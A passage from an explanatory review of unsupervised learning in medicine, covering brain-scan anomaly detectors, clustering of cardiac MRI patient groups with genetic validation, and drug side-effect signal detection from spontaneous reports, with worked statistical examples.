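PatchCore had the fewest false alarms under familiar conditions, but its false-alarm rate was more than 50 times higher on the 1.5-tesla scans. Its Dice scores for strokes were almost equal on known and unseen scanners, so testing only on patients would not have revealed this problem.

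These rates are percentages of points in the scan, not of people, so a rate of 0.08% could still mean a false alarm in every patient. At the benchmark's resolution of one millimetre, a brain has roughly 1.3 million points. If the rate covers only the brain, 0.08% is about 1,000 points, or one cubic centimetre of healthy tissue, which is large compared with many multiple sclerosis lesions. PatchCore's 1.84% would be about 24 cubic centimetres.

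An average can also hide big differences between people. The team ran a further test on 725 healthy adults from a study of ageing. Among the men, the standard deviation of Disyre's false positive rate was twice the average, which suggests that a minority of them accounted for much of the false alarm volume. To plan a radiologist's workload, a hospital would need to know what share of healthy people get at least one alarm, which a rate per point does not measure.

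The ageing study also found that the false positive rate of all eight detectors rose with age. The benchmark lists a single scanner for this cohort, so differences between machines are unlikely to explain the rise. Frotscher and colleagues suggest that the detectors flag normal ageing as disease.

The training data may contribute to the alarms, because more than half of the scans came from two cohorts of people aged 35 or younger, although the oldest person was 89. Some alarms may also mark real changes in the brain. Behrendt and colleagues point out that white matter hyperintensities and tiny bleeds are expected in older people, and nobody had outlined such changes in the healthy volunteers.

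All eight detectors also flagged more healthy tissue in men than in women. On T1 images, the rate was 1.05% in men and 0.60% in women for FAE, and 0.14% and 0.10% for Disyre. Detectors that found lesions well generally had smaller gaps, so in this benchmark there was no trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of the sexes. The benchmark did not determine the cause of the gap.

Age affected lesion detection much less than it affected false alarms. Among the tumour patients, only one detector, UniAD, had significantly lower Dice scores in older people. A developer who tested only on patients could therefore miss the effect of age on false alarms.

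Frotscher and colleagues propose adapting the threshold to the scanner or to the patient's age and sex. A hospital could do this with healthy scans alone, for example by setting a separate limit on false positives for each age group. It still wouldn't know the detector's sensitivity in each group.

### Would more healthy scans help?

Healthy scans are easier to collect than outlined lesions, but gathering more of them may not help most detectors much. When Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on only 92 scans, 3% of the T1 training set, the average Dice score on the validation scans barely changed for any detector except UniAD. False positive rates in the healthy group with familiar conditions also stayed about the same, except for UniAD and IterMask2.

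The team concludes that the methods, not a shortage of data, limit performance. A detector trained only on healthy scans, however many, never learns which deviations matter medically.

The experiment supports this only for scans like those in the training set. The small training set came from the same cohorts as the large one, so the comparison shows that more scans of the same kind add little. It does not test whether scans from many more hospitals, or from more old people, would reduce false alarms in those groups. The experiment also left out RIAD, one of the reconstruction methods, because its training was unstable. It could not show whether PatchCore benefits from more data, because even the main version of PatchCore used a memory bank built from only 92 scans.

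### How often do researchers test elsewhere?

Few studies test their detectors as broadly as this benchmark does. Mahé and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and list the training and test collections of each. In at least ten, the healthy training images came from the same collection as the test lesions, so these studies never tested the detector on scans from a new source.

The tumour collections contain only patients, so their "healthy" images are slices in which no tumour is visible. Frotscher and colleagues argue that such slices hardly represent healthy brains, since a lesion can affect the rest of the brain too.

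Training on a separate healthy cohort avoids that problem, but Behrendt and colleagues warn that the detector may then flag differences in scanner, imaging protocol or patient population as disease. They also found no standard way of evaluating detectors, which makes it hard to judge whether any is ready for clinical use.

Some newer studies do include outside data. *VariaFlow* (2026) introduces a detector that generates several healthy versions of a scan and gives less weight to differences between the scan and those versions in areas where the versions vary. It outperformed earlier diffusion-based methods on data from its own domain and from others.

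*Simple Baselines for Fetal Brain Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) clearly separates internal from external data. The training scans came from 487 normal pregnancies at one centre. The internal test used 606 normal and 110 abnormal cases from the same centre, and the external test used 31 normal and 49 abnormal cases from a public collection.

An external set of that size can reveal a collapse in performance but is too small to measure the false positive rate precisely. Even if a detector flagged none of the 31 normal brains, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 9%. Disease is also present in 61% of the external cases and 15% of the internal ones, so positive predictive values from the two sets would not be comparable.

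### A simulated emergency queue

Knowing which scan to read first would help an emergency department, even without a precise outline of every lesion. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022) built a system for this purpose in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*. They trained a generative adversarial network on CT scans of 34,085 people with normal findings from a large hospital in Seoul. The system rebuilds each new scan as the closest normal one and adds up the differences to give an anomaly score.

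The researchers used labels twice. They selected the normal scans by searching radiologists' reports for signs of disease, and they set the threshold on about 270 emergency scans that a radiologist had sorted by urgency.

The external validation used all 1,795 eligible emergency head scans from a second hospital over five months. Unlike most research test sets, this one kept the natural mix of patients, and 197 of them (11%) had a condition that needed urgent treatment. The detector worked as well there as at the first hospital, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.85, although the two hospitals share a medical school and the same radiologist sorted the cases at both.

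With the threshold unchanged, the system flagged 153 of the 197 emergencies and 305 of the 1,598 other scans. Its positive predictive value was 33%, so two out of three alarms were false. Of the 1,337 scans it did not flag, 44 (about one in 30) were emergencies.

The team also tested a lower threshold, which had caught every emergency in the tuning scans. At the second hospital it caught 96% of emergencies but correctly cleared only 47% of the other scans, so the system would have flagged more than half of all patients.

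Lee and colleagues then simulated the effect on a reading queue. Two radiologists read all 1,795 scans twice, at least two weeks apart, in blocks of about 23. The software moved flagged scans to the front and marked them in red in only one of the two readings of each block. With the software, the median wait for an emergency scan fell from 422.5 to 70.5 seconds.

The 44 emergencies that the software missed waited a median of 71 seconds longer. In an average block, the software moved about six scans to the front of the queue, and a missed emergency had to wait behind all of them. The delay would grow roughly in proportion to the length of the queue. Lee and colleagues call this a risk to patients with critical findings.

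The simulation measured time and did not test whether patients fared better. All the scans in a block were available at the start, whereas in a real department they arrive one by one. Reordering helps only when a queue has built up. The radiologists also had no clinical information, which would normally move some patients ahead anyway.

Age was a weak point here too. The people in the training set were 43 years old on average, while the patients at the second hospital were 60. Lee and colleagues say the system may need to know a patient's age to tell normal shrinkage from disease.

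Detectors could also check images before other software uses them. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) tested this for radiotherapy planning. The AUC was 0.95 for real anomalies in pelvic scans but 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.87) for brain scans. The researchers call the results exploratory.

### Does a detector help radiologists read scans?

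Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Faster and Better*, tested whether a detector makes radiologists more accurate. Their tool, which is simpler than the generative models, learned the usual range of density at every point in the head from 191 normal head CT scans. It scores a new scan by the share of points outside that range and labels it normal, inconclusive or pathological.

Four neuroradiologists with one to ten years of experience each read 80 scans twice, four weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. Half of the scans were normal. With the tool, the readers wrongly classed scans as normal or abnormal in 3 of 320 readings instead of 11. They also missed 17 of 356 individual findings instead of 30, and took an average of 55 seconds per scan instead of 65. The less experienced readers saved the most time on normal scans.

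Without the tool, the readers called a normal scan abnormal ten times and an abnormal scan normal only once. The evidence that the tool prevents radiologists from missing a diseased patient therefore rests on a single reading, although the drop in missed findings is more substantial.

The test conditions were unusually favourable. All 80 scans came from one scanner, and the researchers had set the tool's two thresholds for that scanner using 61 other scans labelled normal or pathological. A hospital with several scanners would need to set the thresholds for each one. The work is modest because it requires labelled scans but not lesion outlines.

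The tool also made no mistakes in this study. It labelled all 40 abnormal scans correctly, cleared 20 of the normal ones and called the other 20 inconclusive, so the study could not show how radiologists behave when the tool wrongly labels a scan as normal, which is the main danger in practice. Finding no misses in 40 abnormal scans is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Lee and colleagues' system missed 22% of emergencies at its second hospital. *Faster and Better* also had four authors who worked for the company that owned the tool, which is another reason to repeat the study independently.

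Neither CT study followed patients prospectively from scan to treatment with the detector in use, and neither paper describes its tool as cleared by a regulator. In a later study by Bercea and colleagues, 16 radiologists rated generated images but made no diagnoses. Mahé and colleagues, who searched the literature up to December 2025, still call for controlled reader studies and prospective validation. They judge accuracy insufficient for routine outlining of lesions, especially small ones.

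## Are the patient groups and measurements that models find in heart scans real?

Models that group patients by their heart scans usually find groups that differ in risk, but the evidence that these groups are separate diseases is weak. Many of them look more like parts of a continuous range from healthier to sicker hearts. There is better evidence that the measurements models learn from scans are real, because many of them vary with people's genes, which were not part of the models' training data.

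### From a moving scan to nine groups

Zheng, Delingette and colleagues (2020) followed the usual steps in *Pathological Cluster Identification by Unsupervised Analysis in 3,822 UK Biobank Cardiac MRIs*. Their scans came from UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined.

1. Extract features. Neural networks outlined the heart's two main pumping chambers, the ventricles, and tracked how the muscle moved. This turned each moving scan into nine numbers, seven for shape and two for motion.
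2. Drop features that repeat each other. One pair was too closely correlated: the volume of the left ventricle when it has emptied, and its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. The ejection fraction is 1 − (emptied volume / full volume), so the overlap is built in. The team dropped it and kept eight features.
3. Fit a clustering model. They used a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The program adjusts the centre, width and tilt of each cloud until together they fit the data as well as possible, then assigns each heart to the cloud it most probably belongs to.
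4. Choose the number of groups.

Hierarchical clustering is a common alternative at the third step. The program starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and the researcher decides when to stop.

Labels entered before any clustering began, because the neural networks had learned to outline hearts from labelled scans.

The fourth step leaves the most room for judgement. Adding a cloud always improves the fit, so the team used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for complexity:

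BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of hearts, *p* the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. A lower BIC is better. With eight features, each extra cloud adds 45 quantities (8 averages, 36 variances and covariances, and the cloud's share of the hearts). For 3,822 hearts, this adds about 371 to the BIC, so an extra cloud is worth adding only if the better fit lowers the BIC by more than that.

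The BIC was lowest for models with three to ten groups, so it did not identify a single best number. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that heart disease must be rare among healthy volunteers, so a group that matched a disease should contain no more than 76 people, or 2%. Models with three to six groups had only large groups, those with seven or eight had one small group, and those with nine or ten had two. The researchers chose the model with nine groups.

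One of the two small groups had 11 people, all with a very large right ventricle. The other had four people, all with a large left ventricle that pumped out less than 30% of its blood. This fits dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart stretches and weakens. These hearts look abnormal, but the team chose nine groups because that number produced small ones, so finding two small groups is not independent evidence that nine is the right number.

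The fitting procedure may also have helped to create the group of four. The group's Gaussian cloud has 44 averages, variances and covariances, all estimated from about four hearts. Unless the software prevents it, a cloud that tightens around a few points can raise the likelihood almost without limit.

Zheng and colleagues checked the two groups with a classifier trained on 100 labelled scans from another collection. It gave the expected diagnosis for all four hearts in one group and seven of the 11 in the other, and classified the remaining four as normal. The classifier relies on the same kind of features as the clustering, so its agreement is mainly evidence that the measurements were extreme. A doctor could find the same 15 people by setting limits on chamber size and ejection fraction.

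The other seven groups contained 99.6% of the volunteers and matched none of the diseases that the team considered.

### Why continuous data also produce groups

Clustering algorithms divide data into groups whether or not the data contain any. Suppose the ejection fractions of 1,000 people are spread evenly from 40% to 70%. An algorithm set to make two groups will cut at 55%, and one set to make three will cut at 50% and 60%. The two-group split even gets a respectable score of about 0.63 on the silhouette index, the measure of group separation introduced earlier.

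Scores in real studies are sometimes much lower. Cardiologists in Manchester clustered 319 patients with ischaemic cardiomyopathy, in which narrowed or blocked arteries weaken the heart. They settled on two groups partly because that number had the highest silhouette index, 0.28. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the index tends to fall as the number of measurements grows, but 0.28 is still weak evidence of a gap between two kinds of patient. The index also cannot be calculated for a single group, so researchers can never use it to conclude that there are no groups.

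The BIC can be calculated for one group, but it is a guide to the true number of groups only if each group is bell-shaped. Many heart measurements have a long tail of unusually large values, and a mixture model may need two or three clouds to describe one lopsided distribution. In that case, the extra clouds don't represent separate types of patient.

Comparing the groups afterwards doesn't show that they are real if the comparison uses the measurements that created them. Zheng and colleagues tested every pair of their seven large groups on all eight features, and 149 of the 168 tests were statistically significant. Continuous data with no separate groups would give similar results. If a program cuts a single bell curve at its middle, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, which is highly significant in any large sample.

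Age can produce such a continuum. Grouping 1,407 adults in northern Belgium by ultrasound measurements of the heart produced three groups with average ages of 38, 60 and 65. After adjustment for age and other risk factors, the oldest group's risk of heart attack, stroke and similar events was still 51% above the cohort's average, so the measurements carried some information beyond age. But gradual changes in the heart with age would be enough to explain the three groups.

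### A small stability check

One way to test patient groups is to repeat the clustering with some of the patients left out. In a made-up example, eight patients have ejection fractions of 35%, 40%, 45% and so on up to 70%. The standard k-means algorithm, which places each patient with the nearest group centre, splits them into two groups between 50% and 55%. If the two lowest patients are left out, the split moves to between 55% and 60%, so the patient at 55% changes groups.

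| Ejection fraction | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering all eight patients | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Clustering these six only | low | low | low | high | high | high |

The Rand index is the share of patient pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the two patients together or because both keep them apart. Six patients make 15 pairs. The groupings agree on 10 of these, with four pairs together in both and six apart in both, so the Rand index is 10/15 = 0.667.

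Some agreement would happen by chance. The first grouping puts seven pairs together and the second puts six together. If the groupings were unrelated, they would put about 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 of the same pairs together and keep 8 × 9 / 15 = 4.8 of the same pairs apart, for an index of 0.507. The adjusted Rand index removes this chance agreement:

(0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.32

One patient changing groups lowered the index to 0.32. With a real gap between the groups, such as four patients with ejection fractions between 35% and 41% and four between 61% and 67%, leaving out the lowest two would not change anyone's group, and the index would be 1.

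In a large sample, however, even an arbitrary cut can be stable. The middle of a continuous range hardly moves between samples of 4,000 people drawn from the same 20,000. If the cut shifts just enough for 1% of people to change sides, the adjusted Rand index for two equal groups is still 0.96. So a high index does not prove that the groups are distinct types, although a low one is good evidence against them.

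Schiratti, Kalaie and colleagues (2026), in *Four-dimensional left ventricular motion clustering reveals cardiovascular phenotypes at population scale*, ran this kind of check on 20,318 UK Biobank hearts. They trained a variational autoencoder on the moving surface of the left ventricle and compressed each short stretch of the heartbeat into 16 latent variables. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these to the four combinations that vary most between hearts, so each heartbeat became a path through a four-dimensional space.

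The team clustered the paths by position into three groups, then by shape into two. Combining the two results gave six groups (three times two), but no test found six clumps in the data.

Their first check split the volunteers into fifths, clustered each fifth separately and compared the results with the clustering of all volunteers. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.91 for position and 0.90 for shape. They had also used this score to choose the number of groups, from two to seven, which, as with the silhouette index, left out the possibility that there were no groups.

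In a second, harder check, the team drew five subsets of 80% of the volunteers and repeated the principal component analysis for each before clustering. The grouping by position was stable, with an average index of 0.91. The index for shape was 0.93, 0.79, 0.43, 0.40 and 0.37 in the five subsets, so the grouping was quite different in three of them. Schiratti and colleagues advise caution about conclusions that rest on shape alone. All six groups depend partly on shape, so that caution applies to them too.

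Neither check involved retraining the autoencoder, which is the step most likely to change the latent variables, so both could miss instability that retraining would reveal.

### Do the groups differ in what happens next?

Researchers often show that patients in one group do worse than those in another as evidence that the groups are real. They report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events such as deaths in one group divided by the rate in another. Three clinical studies show how much the strength of this evidence varies.

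In the largest of the three studies, *Clinical phenotypes among patients with normal cardiac perfusion using unsupervised learning*, Miller, Bednarski and colleagues (2024) looked for groups with different risks among patients whose perfusion scans experts had read as normal. A perfusion scan shows blood flow to the heart muscle at rest and under stress, and most patients who have one get a normal result. *Arrhythmic mitral valve prolapse phenotype* (Akyea, Figliozzi and colleagues, 2024) covers patients with a heart valve that bulges backwards when it closes, which occasionally leads to dangerous heart rhythms. The third is the Manchester study.

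| Patients | Number | Groups | Hazard ratio for the high-risk group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal perfusion scan | 9,849 for training, 12,528 for external testing | 4 | 6.17 (4.64 to 8.20) |
| Mitral valve prolapse, 15 centres | 474 | 2 | 3.79 (1.19 to 12.12) |
| Ischaemic cardiomyopathy, one hospital | 319 | 2 | 3.96 (2.02 to 7.76) |

The perfusion result is the most secure because it comes from patients who weren't used to form the groups. The high-risk group made up a fifth of the external patients, about 2,500 people, and died or had heart attacks at a much higher rate. But the groups largely matched the type of stress test patients had. Almost all patients in two groups had exercised, while most in the other two had needed a drug to stress the heart, which usually means a person is too frail or ill to exercise.

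Needing the drug had a hazard ratio of 3.03 by itself. Miller and colleagues point out that their high-risk group had a higher ratio, so the clustering probably added something. How much it added is hard to judge, because a hazard ratio depends on the comparison group. Comparing the sickest fifth of patients with a low-risk group will normally give a larger ratio than splitting all patients into two groups. The ratios are also unadjusted, so they do not separate the effect of the groups from the effects of age and other known risks.

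The Manchester result is based on 37 patients who had an event during a median follow-up of 13 months. Their most common event was a hospital stay for heart failure, and 12 of them died of heart disease. The published hazard ratio does not adjust for any other risk factors, although 37 events are enough to adjust for three or four by a common rule of ten events per variable.

That matters because the high-risk patients were plainly sicker on measurements that cardiologists already use. Their average ejection fraction was 28%, compared with 43% in the other group, and scar took up 24% of the heart muscle, compared with 13%. Three of the nine clustering variables were ejection fraction and the two volumes that determine it. Zheng and colleagues removed this kind of repetition, but here it gave the heart's pumping function extra weight, so it is not surprising that the groups differ mostly in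 how far the disease has advanced. Comparing the clusters with a simple split on ejection fraction or scar would show whether they predict any better.

The ratio between the groups' risks also fell over time, although the gap stayed at seven to eight percentage points. After one year, about 3% of the low-risk group and 10% of the high-risk group had had an event, a ratio of roughly 3. After four years, the figures were 21% and 29%, a ratio of about 1.4, though few patients had been followed for that long.

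Akyea and colleagues adjusted for the extent of scarring, a known source of dangerous rhythms. Their high-risk group still did worse, which suggests that other features of the scan matter too. But the confidence interval is very wide, ranging from a 19% higher rate of events to a rate twelve times as high.

### Risk, disease and treatment

A group can predict outcomes without being a distinct disease. People with above-average blood pressure have more strokes than people below the average, but blood pressure varies smoothly and the average is not a natural boundary. Splitting patients into two halves by any graded risk will produce a higher-risk group.

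Showing that a group is a distinct disease requires more evidence. Few patients should fall between the groups, and researchers who cluster a new set of patients from scratch should find the same groups. This second test is stricter than the usual external validation, in which researchers assign new patients to the existing groups and compare their outcomes. Groups made by dividing a continuous range of severity can easily pass the usual test, since sicker people do worse in every hospital. Ideally, the groups would also differ in something not used for clustering that suggests a different cause, such as a gene or protein.

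There is some evidence of this last kind for the Schiratti groups. The two highest-risk groups had higher genetic risk scores for heart muscle disease or high blood pressure. People in the sixth group were also more likely to have a cardiac arrest after the scan, with an odds ratio of 7.03 (95% confidence interval 3.12 to 15.84) compared with everyone else. But the odds ratios come from two-way tables that do not adjust for age or sex. The team deliberately preserved differences in heart size, and men have larger hearts. The typical maximum wall thickness in the sixth group was 10.1 mm, close to the male average of 10.3 mm and well above the female average of 8.6 mm, so the group may contain mostly men.

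A patient group can help doctors choose treatment without being a separate disease. Suppose patients in group A have a 4% yearly risk of dying, patients in group B have a 16% risk, and a drug cuts the risk by a quarter in both. That lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point in group A and four in group B, so a doctor might reasonably treat only group B. An ordinary risk score could guide the same choice. The case for regarding the groups as different diseases would be much stronger if the drug helped one and did nothing for the other. Finding that out requires a randomised trial with enough patients in each group to compare the effects.

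None of the clinical studies described here tested a treatment by group. The review *Unsupervised machine learning for cardiovascular disease* (Bresso, Lacomblez and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of clustering in routine care to a lack of accessible tools and rigorous external validation. It recommends identifying the groups, linking them to outcomes and then building a model that can assign new patients to them. Without such a model, doctors cannot tell which group a new patient belongs to. The Schiratti team suggests assigning new patients with its trained autoencoder, but says that clinical use would first need prospective validation and regulatory review.

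### Why two training runs give different measurements

A model can also be useful without grouping patients, if its latent variables work as new measurements of the heart. But training the same model twice on the same scans can give different latent variables.

The reason is that an autoencoder's training score depends on the rebuilt image, and many different sets of latent variables can produce the same image. Suppose one run learns two unrelated variables, size *S* and roundness *R*. Another run might learn

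*A* = (*S* + *R*) / √2 and *B* = (*S* − *R*) / √2

The decoder can recover *S* and *R* exactly from *A* and *B*, so both runs rebuild every heart equally well. But a researcher who compares the runs one variable at a time will find that *A* has a correlation of only 0.71 with both size and roundness. The penalty in a variational autoencoder rules out some of these alternative versions, but not all.

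This problem affected the model with 182 latent variables that Chatterjee describes. It is a diffusion autoencoder, in which an encoder summarises the scan and a diffusion model rebuilds the scan from the summary. Its developers trained it on moving heart scans from UK Biobank five times, from different random seeds, and got 128 latent variables from each run, or 640 in all. They kept only the 182 (28%) that had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a variable from another run. At a limit of 0.5, they would have kept 574.

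The 182 variables include near-copies of the same measurement from different runs, so they are not 182 separate facts about the heart. The developers allowed for only 22 independent traits in their statistics. The 458 variables they dropped are not necessarily noise. In the example above, for instance, *A* and *B* would fail the 0.8 limit although they hold exactly the same information as *S* and *R*.

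### Searching the genome with 36 models

*Unsupervised ensemble-based phenotyping enhances discoverability of genes related to left-ventricular morphology* (Bonazzola, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) turns the differences between runs into an advantage. The team trained many autoencoders on the three-dimensional shape of the full left ventricle, varying the design and the random seed. They kept the 36 runs that rebuilt the surface to within 1 mm on average. These runs had 384 latent variables in total, and 324 remained after the team removed near-duplicates.

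Bonazzola and colleagues then ran a genome-wide association study on each variable, using 48,651 UK Biobank participants of British ancestry. Such a study tests, for each of millions of common DNA variants, whether people who carry the variant tend to have a higher or lower value. Because there are so many tests, researchers usually accept only results with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a false result for each variable. With 324 variables, that limit could let through about 16 false results, so they divided it by 324, to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

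They used two rules:

- An association below the stricter limit counts as significant, however few runs it appears in. This gave 49 regions of the genome.
- An association between the two limits counts as suggestive if it appears in about five or more separate runs. This gave another 25 regions.

Only the weaker associations therefore have to recur across the ensemble. Of the 49 significant regions, the ones around *TTN* and *PLN*, two well-known heart muscle genes, appeared in 35 of the 36 runs, while four others appeared in only three.

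Bonazzola and colleagues see these rare results as the main benefit of the ensemble, since a single run would probably have missed them. But the results depend on the details of training, as false positives would. The stricter limit is a good defence against false positives, and one of the four regions, near the gene *NAV3*, also turned up when the team used a simpler method with no neural network. The best way to tell which results are real is to repeat the test in other people.

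The researchers retested the 49 regions in 5,470 UK Biobank participants whom they had kept out of the main analysis. Of these regions, 28 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the two or three expected by chance. In 47, the effect went in the same direction as in the main analysis. Only seven passed a threshold adjusted for 49 tests, but the second sample was about a ninth the size of the first and would have been too small to confirm many real effects. Of the 25 suggestive regions, 11 had a p-value below 0.05.

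Only nine of the 49 regions had appeared in earlier genetic studies of the left ventricle, and 20 were found only by the ensemble. One of these lies in *STRN*, a gene that earlier research had linked to heart failure. The latent variable most strongly associated with this region describes changes in the tilt of the mitral valve but not in the size of the ventricle. Doctors don't routinely measure this tilt, which may explain why earlier studies missed the region.

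### How far genetic evidence goes

A serious concern about learned measurements is that they might just reflect quirks of the scanner, the software or the training run. Genetic associations are evidence against this, because the autoencoder is not given anybody's DNA, and a person's DNA does not change with the scanner. If a latent variable measured only noise, it would not vary with the same gene variants in a second group of people. Bonazzola and colleagues could use the same participants to train their models and to search for genes because the training did not reward any link with genes, and so could not create one.

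The diffusion autoencoder passed a similar test. Inherited differences accounted for between 4% and 18% of the variation in its latent variables. There were 89 associations between a latent variable and a gene variant, in 42 regions of the genome, because several variables were often associated with the same region. In a further 12,396 participants, 84 of the 89 effects went in the same direction and 51 had a p-value below 0.05.

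However, an inherited trait is not necessarily a trait of the heart. Some of the variants are known for their links to the lungs or bones, and the developers note that both are visible in the cropped scans. A latent variable could therefore partly describe chest shape. Genetic evidence alone would not show this, since chest shape is also inherited. To find out what a variable measures, the developers changed its value and checked how the rebuilt scan changed, for example whether the ventricle grew or its wall thickened.

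A genetic link also doesn't make a measurement useful to a doctor. The latent variables predicted heart disease about as well as conventional measurements did. Genetic risk scores based on them added very little to predictions from age, sex, body mass index and smoking, raising AUC by about 0.5% for one heart rhythm disorder and 0.3% for high blood pressure.

Genetic evidence also supports the measurements more than the groups. Height is strongly inherited, but people don't fall into separate height types. Similarly, we would expect to find genes linked to the size or roundness of the ventricle if hearts varied continuously.

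Finally, nearly all the genetic evidence comes from UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than the general population. In the Schiratti study, 91% of them described themselves as British. This matters for patient groups because their number, size and boundaries depend on who is in the sample. The four volunteers with weak, stretched hearts were one in a thousand in UK Biobank, but patients like them would be common in a heart failure clinic, where the same algorithm would probably draw different boundaries. UK Biobank's position, which Zheng and colleagues cite, is that a cohort doesn't need to be representative to give valid links between a cause and a disease. That is reasonable for a gene that affects the heart in much the same way in everyone, but it does not extend to patient groups.

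Repeating a genetic test on other UK Biobank participants also leaves the scanning protocol and most of the processing unchanged, so the repeat would not reveal a bias that affects every scan in the same way. Schiratti and colleagues say that no comparable dataset of this size exists for external validation. Researchers could still use smaller datasets to test whether the strongest variants shift the learned measurements in the same direction in people of other ancestries and on other makes of scanner.

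## Can unlabelled records reveal unknown drug side effects?

Unlabelled records can point to unsuspected side effects, but they rarely show whether the drug was the cause. One search of old reports found two common medicines that may disturb the heart's rhythm when taken together. Hospital records, cell experiments and a study of patients added evidence for this, but the case is still incomplete. Reports about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine also contained a pattern of symptoms, but large cohort studies found no increased risk of the illnesses that people feared.

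### Reports, health records and insurance claims

Doctors, patients and others send spontaneous reports to the authorities when they suspect that a medicine did harm. The largest collection of these reports is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization. Each report names a suspected drug, which is a weak label because nobody has confirmed that the drug caused the harm.

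Most reactions never reach these collections. According to *Unsupervised Text Clusterisation to characterize Adverse Drug Reactions from hospitalization reports*, people report only 5–10% of reactions. The problem is worst for rare reactions. Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues (2014) note in *A Novel Semisupervised Algorithm for Rare Prescription Side Effect Discovery* that it took 23 years to gather enough evidence that tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, causes cancer of the womb lining in about one patient in 6,000.

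Some cases are reported twice, for example by a doctor and then by a lawyer. A study of two cancer drugs, *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, started with 33,188,305 VigiBase reports and removed 667,322, about 2%, as suspected duplicates. Even one duplicate matters a great deal when a suspected side effect is based on three reports.

Publicity changes who reports suspected side effects and when. Danish newspapers ran critical articles about the HPV vaccine in 2013, and a television documentary about girls with disabling symptoms aired in March 2015. In *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*, Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019) counted 305 serious Danish reports in the five years up to the end of 2014 and 658 in the next two and a half years. The median gap between vaccination and report rose from 477 days to 1,562, so many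 later reports were about vaccinations given years earlier.

Health records include medical events whether or not anyone suspects a drug caused them. Reps and colleagues used a British database of general practice records with about four million patients, 358 million prescriptions and 233 million medical events. Insurance claims cover even more people but hold mostly billing codes. Neither source records whether a drug caused an event, so a program has to guess from timing, for instance by counting the events recorded in the 30 days after a first prescription. Timing can mislead, for example when new patients tell their doctor about old illnesses, which are then recorded as if they had just begun. Reps and colleagues therefore discarded each patient's first year at a practice.

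### Counting reports in a two-by-two table

The standard way to search reports is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. For example, in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016) compared vaccine reports for females aged 9 to 25 and counted those that listed headache and dizziness together with either fatigue or fainting.

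| | With the combination | Without it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine | 596 | 45,184 | 45,780 |
| Other vaccines | 175 | 32,664 | 32,839 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (596 / 45,780) / (175 / 32,839) = 1.30% / 0.53% = 2.44

The uncertainty comes mostly from the two small counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the PRR is

√(1/596 − 1/45,780 + 1/175 − 1/32,839) = 0.086

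which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.89. A common rule flags a pair when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance unlikely. This combination would pass easily.

But a PRR of 2.44 does not mean that the vaccine multiplied the risk by 2.44. The table counts only reports, so it omits people who stayed well and people who fell ill but did not report it. If the combination had been as common in HPV reports as in the others, about 244 HPV reports would have contained it. The signal is therefore an excess of about 350 reports, when an estimated 80 million girls and women had received the vaccine. Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if it affects all drugs and events equally. But if people report 10% of fainting spells after one vaccine and 5% after another, the ratio will be about 2 even when the true risks are the same.

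Publicity can also hide a signal. Suppose liver injury makes up 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%, against 1% for other drugs. The PRR is 2. Then a news story about hair loss brings in 1,000 more reports, none of which mention liver injury. Liver injury now makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the PRR falls to 1.

Very small counts need separate treatment. If chance would produce 0.01 reports of a pair and one arrives, the raw ratio is 100. The information component, which the Uppsala centre developed, adds a half to each number before comparing them:

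IC = log₂[(observed + ½) / (expected + ½)]

For that single report, the result is log₂(1.5 / 0.51) = 1.6, equivalent to a ratio of about 3. With 100 reports against one expected, it is 6.1, or a ratio of 67. The correction pulls the scores of rare pairs towards zero and barely changes those of well-documented pairs. This reduces false alarms but also delays the discovery of rare reactions.

*Semiparametric Panel Count Model, With Applications to Signal Detection* points out that standard measures such as the PRR also leave out the patient's age, sex and country. To account for age, Chandler and colleagues repeated the calculation in four age bands, and the lowest PRR was 2.09.

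### What clustering, topic models and embeddings add

Disproportionality analysis tests one drug and one event at a time, or a combination chosen in advance. If reporters describe the same illness in different words, no single term may stand out. Clustering compares reports by all their symptoms at once.

The Uppsala centre uses latent class analysis, which assumes that each report belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own size and its own probability for every symptom. The program starts by placing reports in classes at random. It then estimates each class's size and symptom probabilities from its current members, reassigns the reports to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps.

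Here is one reassignment with made-up numbers. Class A holds 5% of reports, and its members mention headache 60% of the time and fatigue 50% of the time. Class B holds the other 95%, with 10% and 5%. For a report that mentions both symptoms, the two classes score

- A: 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.0150
- B: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0048

so, leaving all other symptoms aside, the report has a 76% chance of belonging to the small class A.

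A topic model describes each record as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words that tend to occur together. For example, a record might be 70% a "diabetes" topic and 30% a "stomach trouble" topic. This suits hospital notes better than assigning each record to a single class, since many patients have several illnesses at once.

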